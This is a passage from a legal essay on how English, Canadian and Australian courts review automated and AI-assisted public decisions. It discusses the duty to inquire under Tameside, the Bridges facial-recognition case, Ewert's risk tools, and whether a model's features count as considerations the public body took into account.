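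Johnson and Harradine (2024), in *The adequacy of judicial review*, treat *Pintarich* as a hurdle for anyone who wants to challenge an automated decision under Australia's federal judicial review statute. If a letter is not a decision when the official who sent it had not made up his mind, an output that no official saw looks even less like one. The majority in *Pintarich* described the case more narrowly. They had to decide whether an official had used one particular tax power, so they said that cases about what the statute makes reviewable gave them little help. They also accepted that their general description of a decision might not suit every issue. The technology in the case was a form letter, and no model had assessed Pintarich.

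The argument is weaker in England. Casale (2021), in *Around the Black Box*, observes that UK law does not require a mental element, and that the decision under review has typically been the final outcome. The lack of a decision would also have a different effect in a benefits case. Pintarich was left with his debt because only a decision could remove it. If suspending A's benefit were not a decision, the department would have stopped the money without exercising its power to do so, and A could argue that the payments were still due. In any case, the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make many benefit decisions.

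The best reply is that courts can attribute a system's decisions to the authority that chose to use it. Sales (2024) suggests this approach in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, under which "the will of the computer is the will of the authority". Judges already similarly treat the reasons of the councillors who voted as the reasons of the council, which has no mind of its own.

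That settles who made the decision, but not fully what the authority considered. When judges attribute a reason to a council, some councillor usually held it and may have said so in a debate. But possibly nobody ever thought that a late application deserves 12 points. A court would then have to hold that the department took the hour of the application into account simply by running a model that used it. *Wednesbury* doesn't rule that out, but Lord Greene had no occasion to consider it.

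### What the court sees when an official signs

Because a human official makes an AI-assisted decision, the sceptics make a different objection. They argue that the judge reviews whether the official's reasons are lawful but does not examine the model's contribution.

Canada has tested this most often, through litigation about Chinook, a tool that its immigration department built in 2018 to handle a growing number of visa applications. Chinook displays application details in a spreadsheet and offers officers ready-made reasons for refusal, which they can adapt. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022), the department's account for a parliamentary committee, reports that a sample study in December 2020 found an efficiency gain of 18 to 30 per cent.

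The leading case is the Federal Court of Canada's *Haghshenas v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023). Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian citizen, wanted a work permit to start a business installing lifts and escalators. A visa officer refused it, noting that the business plan forecast more than $540,000 in first-year profit without evidence of a single client and left out the cost of a warehouse. Haghshenas argued that the decision rested on artificial intelligence and could not be reasonable until the department explained how machine learning had replaced human input.

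Justice Brown dismissed the claim. He accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, but the evidence was that an officer had made the decision. He called the use of AI irrelevant and said the court's job was to ask whether the decision was reasonable, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used". Any other approach, he said, would "elevate process over substance".

Justice Brown may have been reviewing a decision that involved less AI than he supposed. Karas and Asadi (2026) report in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* that the department describes Chinook as an Excel-based tool that does not use AI for decisions and neither makes nor recommends them. This limits the case as evidence about machine learning. But his reasoning did not depend on the tool's simplicity, and a judge who followed it could uphold a refusal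 that relied on an opaque risk score if an officer wrote sensible reasons.

Later challenges to the tool itself have also failed. Karas and Asadi report that the applicant in *Raja* (2023) had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to miss anything important. In the Federal Court of Canada's *Juarez Lopez v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2025), the applicant pointed out that the officer's reasons and the note that Chinook had been used had the same time stamp. Justice Grammond replied that the time stamp did not show how long the officer had spent on the file. The evidence neither displaced the presumption that officers consider everything in front of them nor showed that the tool had unduly influenced the officer.

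Applicants have done better when they ignored the software and challenged the reasons for the decision. The fullest example is the Federal Court of Canada's *Mehrara v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2024). Fatemah Mehrara, who trained as a chemical engineer and whose production company had stopped operating during the pandemic, had a place on a management course. She explained in detail how it would help her run a new business. The officer, using Chinook, refused her application and wrote that the course was not a logical progression. Justice Battista quashed the refusal because the officer had not explained why that conclusion was preferable to her evidence. He kept the presumption that officers read the whole file, but said it should not be hard to rebut when important evidence is missing from the reasons, since that omission can be enough.

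Justice Grammond had found similar faults in two Chinook cases in 2023. In *Safarian*, the officer's notes were largely boilerplate and the reasons were illogical. In *Khosravi*, the officer had barely engaged with a detailed study plan, and Justice Grammond added that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application. In February 2026, the Federal Court of Canada drew the same inference from an officer's silence in *Akbar Pour Shandiz v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration*. The officer had complained of a lack of detail but never mentioned the applicant's six-page study plan.

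These cases are the best reply to the sceptics, but they answer only half of the argument because they are, in substance, successful complaints about ignored evidence. A court can detect an omission by comparing what the applicant sent with what the officer wrote, but it cannot detect reliance on a bad factor inside a score that way. If an official wrote that A's declared income did not match other records, A could show that the official had ignored the employer's letter. A could not tell from the reasons that, without the 10 points for A's postcode, the score would have been 57, below the threshold, and the official might never have looked at the claim.

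Justice Battista touched on this problem in *Mehrara*. According to an affidavit, the department had a separate tool that scanned incoming applications for patterns that algorithms had found in past cases that ended badly. The results could lead to an investigation, and a "risk indicator" could appear in Chinook. He said that if the tool produced problematic categories, "concerns regarding bias or improper considerations could arise". He did not have to decide the point, because the evidence described safeguards between the tool and the categories shown to officers, and Mehrara's file carried no risk indicator. He warned that the department's daily deletion of the material Chinook generated might not be best practice, especially where a file carried a risk indicator.

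English law can deal with such a case better than Canadian law can. Canadian judges test whether the officer's reasons justify the outcome, and Justice Battista thought an officer's earlier thoughts only marginally relevant to that. *Haghshenas* does not transfer directly to English law, because Lord Greene expressly allowed a court to investigate what the authority took into account, so a reasonable explanation does not save a decision that also rested on a prohibited consideration. But, as Sales notes, English public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, although statute or fairness often requires them. A claimant may therefore have a better legal argument but less written evidence to support it.

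An official's signature does not prove that the official did the work. Casale cites an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people who relied on faulty automated advice were right 59 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for people without the advice. She also reports that Durham's chief constable was concerned that officers might be reluctant to depart from the force's risk tool, HART. The rule against acting under dictation, which forbids officials to defer mindlessly to someone else, could apply to the worst cases. But Casale doubts that it would apply where the decision-maker had a part in setting up the system, for instance by helping to choose the training data.

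### Errors that nobody can trace

Casale agrees that the faults of machine learning correspond to established grounds of review, and names inaccuracy, rigidity, misleading correlations and automation bias. Her main argument is that these faults are hard to prove, because complex models are opaque even to technical experts. HART had 4.2 million decision points, many of them dependent on earlier ones. Someone who sees the output and some of the inputs cannot work out what connected them. Casale argues that a court therefore cannot determine whether the process was lawful.

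The difficulty is greatest with proxies. A model's designers may leave a factor out, but the model may reconstruct it from other features. In the challenge to the Home Office's visa tool, the claimants argued that nationality was a proxy for race. Casale points out that any irrelevant consideration can return in this way, including ones that discrimination law does not cover. Suppose A's department deleted the postcode from its model. The number of recent moves and the hour of the application might together carry much of the same information. A could read the full list of features, see no reference to where anyone lives, and still have a higher score for living on a particular estate.

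But Casale moves too quickly from saying that nobody can trace the whole route to a decision to saying that a court cannot review it. If the postcode is an open input, A can plead reliance on it from the list of features, without knowing how it interacts with the others. In *KM*, the UK Supreme Court upheld a care budget although Lord Wilson did not fully understand the formula, and judges could find a decision unlawful on similarly incomplete knowledge. Casale also describes models as continually changing their own parameters. Some do, but a department can keep a model fixed until it chooses to retrain it, so experts can test a stable version.

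Sales offers a stronger reply. He suggests that if a public authority cannot explain in evidence how its system works, courts may have to presume that the decision was unlawful and require a human official to take it again. This would reverse the position in *Wednesbury*, where Lord Greene placed the burden of proof on the person alleging a breach. Until a court adopts this presumption, Casale's argument still largely holds for proxies.

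Her own solution avoids the model's reasoning altogether. Under the *Carltona* principle, named after a case of 1943, civil servants may exercise a minister's powers because the minister remains answerable for what they do. Casale treats the use of a machine-learning model as a similar transfer of power, and asks whether the minister was entitled to make it. She takes three limits from the case law:

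- **Seriousness.** In *Adams* (2020) the UK Supreme Court held that the Secretary of State had to decide personally whether to intern Gerry Adams without trial, because the consequences were so grave.
- **Seniority.** In *Oladehinde* the House of Lords allowed immigration inspectors to issue notices of intention to deport, having regard to their rank and their 22 and 24 years of experience. For a model, Casale suggests, a court might look at how consistent its outputs are.
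- **Accountability.** In *Bourgass* (2015) prison staff could not themselves authorise long periods of solitary confinement, because the rule existed to give prisoners a check by officials from outside the prison.

A claimant could argue any of these without examining the model's inner workings. Casale considers three objections to treating a model as a delegate at all, which she takes from the American scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr. They are that machines have no interests of their own, that officials still specify what machines do, and that most will serve as measuring instruments, which the law already permits. She answers that a learning system works out for itself how to reach a result and can make inferences that its operators never specified. The comparison with instruments is harder to dismiss when an official reads a model's score alongside other evidence.

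For assisted decisions, Casale has to show that the output was itself a decision. She relies on cases such as *Gibb*, where an authority with a duty to accommodate Romani people also had a duty to determine who was Romani, and could not delegate that determination. By analogy, a power to suspend doubtful claims includes judging whether a claim is doubtful, and an official who lets a score of 60 settle that question has delegated the judgement.

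Where the 1998 Act lets a computer decide, Parliament has authorised the transfer, so A's department would have an answer that Casale's examples do not address. Even if a *Carltona* claim succeeded, A would get a decision from a human being but no ruling on whether that person could consider A's postcode.

### How much the shortage of rulings proves

In 2021, Casale counted one successful challenge in the UK courts to the use of a machine-learning system. In that case, Edward Bridges objected to South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that the force lacked clear guidance on where it could use the cameras, had prepared a faulty data protection assessment, and had not done enough to check the software for discrimination. Bridges won under human rights, data protection and equality law, not on either relevance ground.

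The equality ruling was nevertheless close to a ruling on relevant considerations. The Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, which works much like a mandatory consideration. The court held that a human check on the results did not satisfy the duty, and that the police could not simply accept the manufacturer's view that the product was fair. The ruling concerned what the force had considered before it used the system, and did not identify an irrelevant factor behind any particular match.

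The absence of a relevance ruling from Casale's count is weak support for the sceptics' view that such claims are hopeless. The count covers only successful challenges and stops in 2021. Public bodies also have reason to give up before a hearing if they expect to lose, as the Home Office may have done when it abandoned its visa tool in 2020. That challenge might have produced a judgment on how the tool used nationality in its risk ratings. Claimants have reason to prefer other grounds, since a breach of a written statutory duty is easier to prove than a bad factor inside a model. People who never learn that a model scored them will not sue.

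None of this helps the opposing view either. A settlement shows that a department did not want to defend its system, but it gives later judges no ruling on the law. The Canadian record is better evidence because applicants there made the argument about software and judges ruled on it. Karas and Asadi surveyed the cases in July 2026 and found that the Federal Court had never held a decision unfair or unreasonable merely because an officer used Chinook. Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, notes the difficulty behind those results, which is that applicants must show how the technology affected their case but often cannot get the information they need to do so. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* says that *Mehrara* entitles an individual to know "not much at all" about the use of AI, though it doubts that Chinook is AI.

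### Legislation as the remedy

Anyone persuaded by these arguments will look to Parliament, which could, for example, pass a statute naming the factors a model may use for a particular kind of decision. For the benefit in A's case, the statute might permit income records and changes of address and exclude everything else. A court could then compare the statutory list with the model's features, and the midnight and postcode points would be unlawful without the court having to ask who had thought about them. Judges would still apply Lord Greene's rules, but Parliament would have supplied the list of prohibited considerations that most statutes lack.

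Such a list would also fill a gap in equality law. As Casale explains, the Equality Act protects only certain characteristics, and using a proxy counts as direct discrimination only if the proxy corresponds exactly to one of them. A model that marks down people from poorer neighbourhoods may therefore fall outside the Act. But the list would not stop a permitted feature from acting as a proxy. If frequent moves are a sign of poverty, a model limited to income records and address changes can still penalise A for being poor. Parliament would also need to regulate results, for example by requiring departments to test how often the model wrongly flags people from different areas.

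The other option is for a statute to bar models from some decisions. Casale hopes judges will do this through *Carltona*, but a statute would let a department know the limits before it bought a system. It would also remove the problem of tracing, since a claimant would only have to prove that the department used a model. However, a ban would exclude good models as well as bad ones. Sales argues that automation can make decisions more consistent and accurate, and a ban would give up those gains wherever it applied.

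Legislatures have so far been more willing to authorise automated decisions than to specify what those decisions may take into account. Justice Kerr mentioned a 2011 Australian statute on business names that treats a computer program's decision as the agency's own. Johnson and Harradine report that such provisions are becoming more common and may overcome the problem in *Pintarich*, but they want clearer rights of review for the people affected. The UK's 1998 Act has the same limitation, which the Law Commission could address in the project it began in 2025. A provision that only names the computer as a lawful decision-maker would answer the objection about minds but would not help A challenge the 12 points.

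## The view that courts should ask what the public body knew about the system

Even if nobody can work out how the postcode and the hour of the application combined in claimant A's score, A can ask what the department knew about its model when it chose to rely on it. Perhaps nobody had checked how often the model was wrong, or for which claimants. The evidence is in contracts, test reports and emails, which a judge can read without understanding the model. The legal basis for the question is the duty to inquire. A department that never tested its model may have breached that duty whether or not the postcode made any difference, so A does not have to identify an irrelevant factor first.

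### Tameside and its two questions

The duty comes from a dispute about grammar schools. In November 1975 the Education Secretary approved a plan by the Labour council of Tameside, near Manchester, to end selection by ability in its secondary schools. The opposition party campaigned to keep the five grammar schools and took control of the council at the local elections in May 1976. About 3,000 children were due to start secondary school that September, and the new council had to choose which of them would fill 240 grammar school places. It proposed to use school reports, records and interviews, but three teachers' unions threatened not to cooperate.

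Under section 68 of the Education Act 1944, the Education Secretary could give a council directions if he was "satisfied" that it was proposing to act unreasonably. On 11 June he ordered Tameside to carry out the old plan for comprehensive schools. The council resisted and won in the House of Lords in *Secretary of State for Education and Science v. Tameside MBC* (1976). Lord Diplock held that "unreasonably" meant conduct that no sensible authority would adopt, so the minister's preference for comprehensive schools gave him no ground to intervene. He then condensed Lord Greene's two rules on relevance into two questions: did the minister ask himself the right question, and did he "take reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information" needed to answer it?

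The right question was whether, given the unions' threat, the council was unreasonable in still pursuing its plans on 11 June. To answer it, the minister needed to form a view on whether head teachers would keep refusing to help once they knew he would not stop the council. Neither his letter nor his department's evidence showed that he had thought about this.

A claimant who relies on *Tameside* is therefore still using the relevance grounds, in Lord Diplock's shorter version. But the case gives less guidance on information than its fame suggests. Lord Diplock based his decision on the minister's failure to ask the right question, so he did not have to rule on how much the minister should have found out, and later judges had to settle that.

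### How much inquiry the law demands

The courts set the standard low. The main authority arose from the discovery of Richard III's skeleton in Leicester. UK Human Rights Blog's *Richard III* (2014) recounts how the Plantagenet Alliance, a group representing collateral descendants of the king, challenged the plan to rebury him in Leicester Cathedral because the Justice Secretary had not consulted them or the wider public. Harwood, a barrister, explains in Local Government Lawyer that three High Court judges dismissed the claim.

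In *Balajigari & Ors v SSHD* (2019), the Court of Appeal adopted the principles from *Plantagenet*. A public body need take only reasonable steps to inform itself, and it decides how and how far to inquire. A judge may not intervene merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. The judge must ask whether any reasonable authority could have thought the material the body had was sufficient. Any missing information must be so important or central that the decision was irrational without it.

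The Home Secretary refused the claimants in *Balajigari* permission to settle in the UK on the ground that they had dishonestly misstated their earnings. They argued that the Home Secretary should first have asked HMRC, the tax authority, how it had dealt with the errors in their tax returns, since HMRC distinguishes careless mistakes from deliberate ones. The Court of Appeal held that the Home Secretary was allowed to ask HMRC but did not have to. The claimants knew whether HMRC had penalised them and could say so themselves, provided the Home Office warned them that it was minded to refuse. The court held that fairness required this warning.

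That reasoning does not carry over easily to a model. Claimant A can send the department a letter from the payroll office but cannot tell it how often its model flags people who have done nothing wrong. Only the department and its supplier can measure that. A warning letter would not help, because the claimant would have nothing to put in the reply. So although the argument for a duty to inquire failed in *Balajigari*, one of the main reasons it failed does not apply when the unknown fact is about the tool.

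The judgment also includes a principle that favours claimants. The wider the discretion, the more important it is that the decision-maker has all the relevant material. Officials with a wide discretion have few statutory criteria to apply, so they have more room to rely on a score. In A's case the statute probably fixes most of the conditions of entitlement, so the principle matters less.

### Extending the duty to the tool

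In the cases so far, the missing information was about the dispute itself: what head teachers would do, or what HMRC had decided. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that when AI materially influences a decision, the authority must also make reasonable inquiries into whether the system is suitable and reliable. How extensive those inquiries must be depends on the statute and on how heavily the authority relies on the output.

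This view extends the case law, though not by much. A judge would surely rule against an official who relied on a breath-testing device that nobody had calibrated. Facts about a tool's performance are also systemic information, meaning information about how a public body's work affects people in general. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps*, a review of the law on when public bodies must collect such information, treats both *Tameside* and equality law as sources of this obligation.

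Huq writes about what Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, calls augmented decision-making, in which a system offers a recommendation or a first classification and a human reviews it and acts on it. Butler's subject is the law on delegation within government, which Casale hoped would provide much of the control over models. Butler concludes that the doctrine faces serious difficulty in accommodating algorithmic decisions. The duty to inquire avoids part of that difficulty, because a court applying it assumes that the official made the decision and asks what information the official had. The court does not have to decide whether the department handed its power to a machine.

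This view also suits the problem of automation bias. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) quotes a 1996 definition by Mosier and Skitka, in which people treat a machine's prompts as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Relying on prompts in this way is close to a failure to inquire.

A's department would check suitability by asking what the model predicts and whether that matches the legal test for suspending a claim. It would check reliability by asking how often the model is wrong, and the answer depends heavily on which figure the department requests. Suppose the supplier tested the model on 1,000 past claims, 50 of which were wrong.

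| | Flagged by the model | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 40 | 10 |
| Correct claims | 60 | 890 |

The model classified 930 of the 1,000 claims correctly, so the supplier can truthfully advertise it as 93 per cent accurate. Yet 60 of the 100 people it flagged had made correct claims. An official who knows only the accuracy figure will think a flag is strong evidence against A, when it is more likely to be wrong than right. If the official uses flags to stop payments, the proportion of mistaken flags seems central enough to satisfy even the *Plantagenet* test. If the flags only decide which files an investigator opens first, a reasonable authority might well proceed without knowing that proportion, since opening a file has little effect on the claimant.

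Paul Craig, who wrote the textbook *Administrative Law* (10th edition, 2025), doubts that this test is strong enough. According to Huq, Craig wants judges to expect more inquiry from an authority when AI plays a large part in its decision. Craig questions whether the *Wednesbury* standard is adequate and suggests closer review where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard can meet the concern because the information a rational official needs depends on the circumstances. When an authority relies more on a recommendation, facts about the system become more central, so the authority must find out more even though the threshold stays the same.

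The disagreement makes no difference in extreme cases. A department that stopped payments relying only on a brochure would lose under either standard. But suppose the department had asked for both figures and had staff quickly check the flagged claims, but never asked whether the errors fell mostly on shift workers, whose irregular pay makes their claims look odd. Some reasonable authorities would have stopped there, so A probably loses on Huq's approach. On Craig's, a judge could hold that the department should have inquired further because people's income was at stake. Huq's version is easier for a judge to adopt because it keeps to a test that the Court of Appeal has approved. However, it also lets the department decide, within broad limits, how much to find out about its own model. Craig has the better argument for decisions that take away someone's income or liberty.

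### The gap in data protection law

Huq turns to *Tameside* partly because the safeguards in data protection law do not cover assisted decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added Articles 22A to 22D to the UK GDPR. Article 22A sets out the test of meaningful human involvement that separates automated decisions from assisted ones. Article 22B keeps strict conditions for automated decisions that use special category data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. Article 22C gives people affected by a significant automated decision the right to be told about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make further rules by regulation, including on which kinds of case count as having meaningful human involvement.

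If A's payments stop automatically at 60 points, A has all the rights in Article 22C. If an official reads the file, gives the score real weight and stops the payments, A has none of those rights, although the model may have influenced the result just as much. The official's review is supposed to protect A and may do so, but it also removes A's specific right under the Regulation to contest the decision.

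A still has some data protection rights. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London Councils, points out that people can object to any processing of their data that an authority carries out as a public interest task. The authority must then stop unless it can show compelling legitimate grounds, and someone has to consider the objection to decide whether it can. The wider data protection principles also apply. But an objection to processing is an indirect way to challenge a benefits decision, and it does not oblige the department to find out how well its model works.

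Together, the two regimes may put some useful pressure on a department. To stay outside Article 22C, it must show that its official's involvement was meaningful, which under the Information Commissioner's draft guidance includes understanding the system's logic and limitations. An official who knows nothing about the error rate will struggle to show that understanding. The department would then have to accept that Article 22C applies or produce evidence of what the official knew, the same evidence A needs for a *Tameside* claim.

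### Bridges: a police force that had not checked

The nearest English precedent is Edward Bridges's case against South Wales Police, which began a trial of live facial recognition in May 2017 using a system called AFR Locate. According to the official summary of the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the software picked up to 50 faces a second out of a live camera feed and compared them with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people who were wanted or otherwise of interest to the police. It deleted the image if it found no match. Otherwise it raised an alert, and an officer usually compared the two pictures before deciding whether to intervene.

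The cameras may have scanned 500,000 faces over about 50 deployments, probably including that of Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who was near them in Cardiff city centre in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition the following March. He was not on a watchlist. The lower court dismissed his claim in 2019, but he won on three of his five grounds of appeal. Two of those three, the lack of clear guidance and the faulty data protection assessment, did not concern testing the software. The appeal judges rejected his argument that the intrusion was disproportionate, because the potential benefits were great and the effect on him was minor.

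Bridges also succeeded on a third ground, the public sector equality duty, which is the "due regard" duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010. He complained that the force had never found out whether the software was biased, though he did not allege that it was.

The police relied on figures from one of their officers, PC Dominic Edgell, who had reviewed about a year of deployments. Those deployments produced 290 alerts, of which 82 were true matches and 208 were false.

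| | Alerts | True | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 82% |
| All | 290 | 82 | 208 | 72% |

Some of the false alerts for women came from two faces on the watchlist that the software's supplier would call "lambs", meaning faces so generic that they match many others. Edgell classed 98 per cent of the people in true alerts and 98.5 per cent of those in false alerts as "white north European". He concluded that he had seen no bias.

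The Court of Appeal replied that these were the wrong statistics. Edgell knew who had set off an alert but not who had walked past without doing so, because the system had deleted those images. The comparison between men and women depends on those missing figures. If equal numbers of men and women passed the cameras, the software wrongly flagged women less often than men, but if women made up a fifth of the crowd, it wrongly flagged them nearly three times as often. The judges accepted that the force could not recover the figures, because the images were deleted to protect privacy. But the software might still have had a built-in bias, and somebody needed to test for it.

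Nobody outside the manufacturer could properly check the software for bias. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, said that a system trained on an unbalanced set of faces may produce more false alarms for some groups. He added that the police did not appear to know what was in the training data. Paul Roberts, who worked for the software's supplier, answered that the set contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. He said its exact make-up and sources were commercially sensitive. Jain replied that this was not enough to rule out bias.

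The judges declined to decide which expert was right. It was enough that the force had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software had no unacceptable bias. They said the supplier's wish for secrecy "may be understandable" but did not enable the police to discharge a duty that they could not delegate. They also noted that the force had obtained Roberts's evidence only in response to the litigation. The project's status as a trial did not help the force's case, because a trial is when an authority most needs to gather such information.

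This reasoning is attractive to someone like A because it removes the need to prove that the model is biased. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, present the case as one about whether the government or the person affected should carry the burden of testing a government algorithm. The lower court had treated the lack of firm evidence of discrimination as decisive. The Court of Appeal said that this "put the cart before the horse", because the duty exists to stop an authority from overlooking information that it should take into account.

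The duties in *Bridges* and *Tameside* both require reasonable steps to find things out, but the standard in *Bridges* is stricter. The judges in *Bridges* asked for themselves whether the police force had done all that it reasonably could. In a *Tameside* claim, they would have had to ask whether any reasonable force could have been content with what it knew. The police had no specific warning about this software in April 2017, so they might have won on that more lenient test.

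### Ewert: risk tools that nobody had validated

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018) is closer to A's case, because it concerned scores that officials used in decisions about individuals. Jeffrey Ewert, who identifies as Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, was serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder. The prison service had assessed him for psychopathy and the risk of reoffending with five psychological and statistical tools. The tools' designers had developed and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people, and no research had confirmed that they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

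A statute required the service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it used about an offender was as accurate, up to date and complete as possible. The Supreme Court of Canada held, by seven judges to two, that a tool's results were information about an offender and that the service had broken the duty. The service had known for years that the tools might be culturally biased and had kept using them without checking, although research was feasible. According to the Yellowhead Institute's *Ewert v Canada*, the service had said in 2005 that it would review the tools. A judge and an appeal court relied on that planned review when they dismissed an earlier case brought by Ewert, but the service never completed the research.

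Ewert's constitutional claims failed because he had no evidence that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners. His statutory claim succeeded because of the same gap in the research. The contrast is probably the clearest example of what a duty to inquire adds. If a claimant must prove that a tool is wrong, an authority that never tests its tool is safer from challenge than one that does. An authority with a duty to test can no longer benefit from the lack of evidence.

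The service's long knowledge of the problem would help a claimant at common law too. An official may rationally trust a tool, at least for a while, if they have heard no criticism of it, but their position is much weaker if they have read a credible warning and done nothing. Under *Tameside*, A should therefore look for complaints, audits or published research that reached the department before it stopped the payments.

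Justice Rowe, dissenting in part, read the statute more narrowly. He thought "information" meant facts about a prisoner, such as age, criminal record or courses taken, and that the service only had to record the test scores correctly. In his view, someone who objected to the way officials used the scores should seek judicial review of a particular decision. An English judge could face the same choice under the UK GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate. A's score of 67 is accurate in Justice Rowe's sense if the department added up the points correctly, even if the points are poor predictors.

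Even the majority gave Ewert only a declaration that the service had broken the law. He would have to bring a separate claim to overturn any decision officials had made using the tools.

### When the authority has inquired

*Bridges* and *Ewert* each depended on a statutory duty. The equality duty applies to public authorities generally, but it covers only characteristics that the Act protects. It would oblige A's department to consider whether the points for late applications fall more heavily on one ethnic group, but not whether they fall more heavily on shift workers as such. The Canadian provision covers information about offenders, and many English powers have no equivalent. Where no such duty applies, A can rely only on the common law and must meet the *Plantagenet* threshold.

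Some authorities will also say that they cannot investigate the systems they use. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) criticised technology companies' freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, which often have fewer resources and are not best placed to identify risks. The committee wants responsibility to lie with whoever is best able to prevent harm. Judicial review cannot move responsibility to the supplier, because the claim is against the public body. A small council might reasonably rely on an independent test instead of doing its own. If the supplier refuses to allow any test, the council can buy a different system, and before it signs the contract it has the most power to insist on one. *Bridges* suggests that judges will not be sympathetic to an authority that agreed to secrecy and then says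 it did not know how the system worked, at least where equality is concerned.

A more basic limit is that an authority can inquire thoroughly and still use a factor that the law forbids. Suppose A's department commissioned an independent study before it switched the model on. The study covered real claims, reported how many flags were mistaken and found no great difference between areas or groups. The official who handled A's case had read it. No court would find a breach of the duty to inquire. Yet the model still added 10 points for A's postcode, and if the statute prohibits the department from considering where a claimant lives, the study does not make that lawful. A duty to find out how well a model predicts would not exclude a forbidden factor like this, which may be in the model because it predicts well.

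The study might still help A in another way, because a competent evaluator would probably list the features and estimate how much each one mattered. Once managers have read that the postcode is worth 10 points and decided to keep it, they can hardly say that nobody in the department thought about it. A department that foresaw this might prefer not to commission the study. The duty to inquire is useful partly because it makes avoiding the study risky too.

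## Whether a model's feature is a consideration the public body took into account

Most claimants will have no study to prove that managers knew about the postcode points and kept them. To win on irrelevant considerations, A has to establish that the department took the postcode into account (attribution), even if no official ever looked at it, and that the law required the department to leave it out (relevance).

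Williams separates two stages at which relevance can arise. The system first uses various factors to produce an output, and a human decision-maker then decides how much relevance to give that output. The output is easy to attribute to the public body, because the official has the 67 points on the screen. The factors behind it are harder to attribute. Williams describes the system as taking those factors into account, but a court reviews the public body, so A needs a reason to treat the model's 10 points as the department's own.

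### Attributing a feature to the department

A court could look at how the department designed or bought the model. Somebody chose which records to feed into it and could have left the postcode out. Williams favours holding authorities accountable for such choices. Private companies build many of these systems and may see the selection of features as a technical matter, but Williams argues that policy decisions about relevant factors belong to the public authority. Officials may therefore have to investigate a system before they buy it, or even help to design it. Williams adds that a court may find more to review than it would in a human decision. A caseworker who distrusts people from a certain estate is unlikely to write that down, whereas the list of inputs and the labels that staff gave to past cases are deliberate and usually recorded.

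On this approach the model is like a written policy. If a manual told staff to add 10 points for a postcode, no court would ask whether the clerk who added them had thought about geography. The approach is weaker when the supplier picked the features and the department never asked what they were. A judge could hold that a department adopts the features of any model it buys, but that would make the department responsible without a finding that anyone there had considered them. A claimant must also normally seek judicial review promptly and within three months, and the department may have bought the model years ago. A would therefore have to challenge the suspension itself and argue that the department applied its old choice again when it stopped the payments.

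That argument is close to another view, that the department takes the postcode into account every time it uses the score. On this view, which fits Sales's suggestion that the will of the computer is the will of the authority, it makes no difference who chose the feature. This seems right for automated decisions. The department's system read A's postcode, added 10 points and stopped the money, and nothing else happened that could count as the department considering A's case.

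Assisted decisions are harder, because officials rely on other people's work without adopting everything behind it. An official who accepts a doctor's report does not take into account every textbook the doctor read. But a doctor exercises independent judgement and answers for it, while the department runs the model itself on its own data about A. The model is more like a junior caseworker who reads the file and makes a recommendation. If the caseworker had marked A down for living on an estate, the department could hardly deny considering A's address just because the senior official saw only the recommendation.

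The department would prefer to say that the official considered only the score of 67 points, and that the postcode was just one of the inputs used to calculate it. The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* came close to this view when it looked for reliance on sex in the judge's stated reasons and not in the score.

Benefits law will oblige the department to consider some facts, such as A's income. In an automated decision, only the model has processed A's income. If the model's features are not the department's considerations, the department has ignored A's income, and the suspension is unlawful for that reason. The same is true if an official suspends the claim because of the score without ever opening the income records. If the department relies on its model to show that it considered the income mismatch, it must also accept that it considered the postcode.

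| When the department considers the postcode | Automated decision | Assisted decision |
|---|---|---|
| When it designs or buys the model | A can challenge any feature it chose | The same, if the score influenced the official |
| Each time it uses the score | A can challenge any feature the model used | The same, if the score influenced the official |
| Never, because it considers only the score | No feature counts, including those the law requires | A must show that the official considered the postcode separately |

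Attribution at each use is the most convincing rule for automated decisions. For assisted decisions, the features should count only if the official gave the score real weight, since an official may glance at a score and then decide on the rest of the file. The software's design may help to show whether the official gave it that weight. *Immigration AI in 2025* (Kapadia, 2025) summarises Guardian reporting on IPIC, a Home Office system that recommends enforcement action against migrants. Officials who reject a recommendation must explain why in writing, but they can accept one with a single click. An official who clicked "accept" and recorded nothing else would struggle to show that the decision rested on anything other than the recommendation.

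### Whether correlation is enough

Suppose a court accepts that the department considered both the postcode and the hour of the application. Both features must predict errors, because the program gave them points. For Richard Berk, that is enough to let a designer use them. He argues that if shoe size helps to predict reoffending, other things being equal, it can go into the model, and "[w]hy shoe size matters is immaterial".

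Oswald imagines that the remark was partly a joke, but she thinks it shows lawyers and statisticians misunderstanding each other about relevance. She would ask whether shoe size would be a relevant consideration if an official assessed the risk without the model. If it would not, she questions whether it should be an input to the model.

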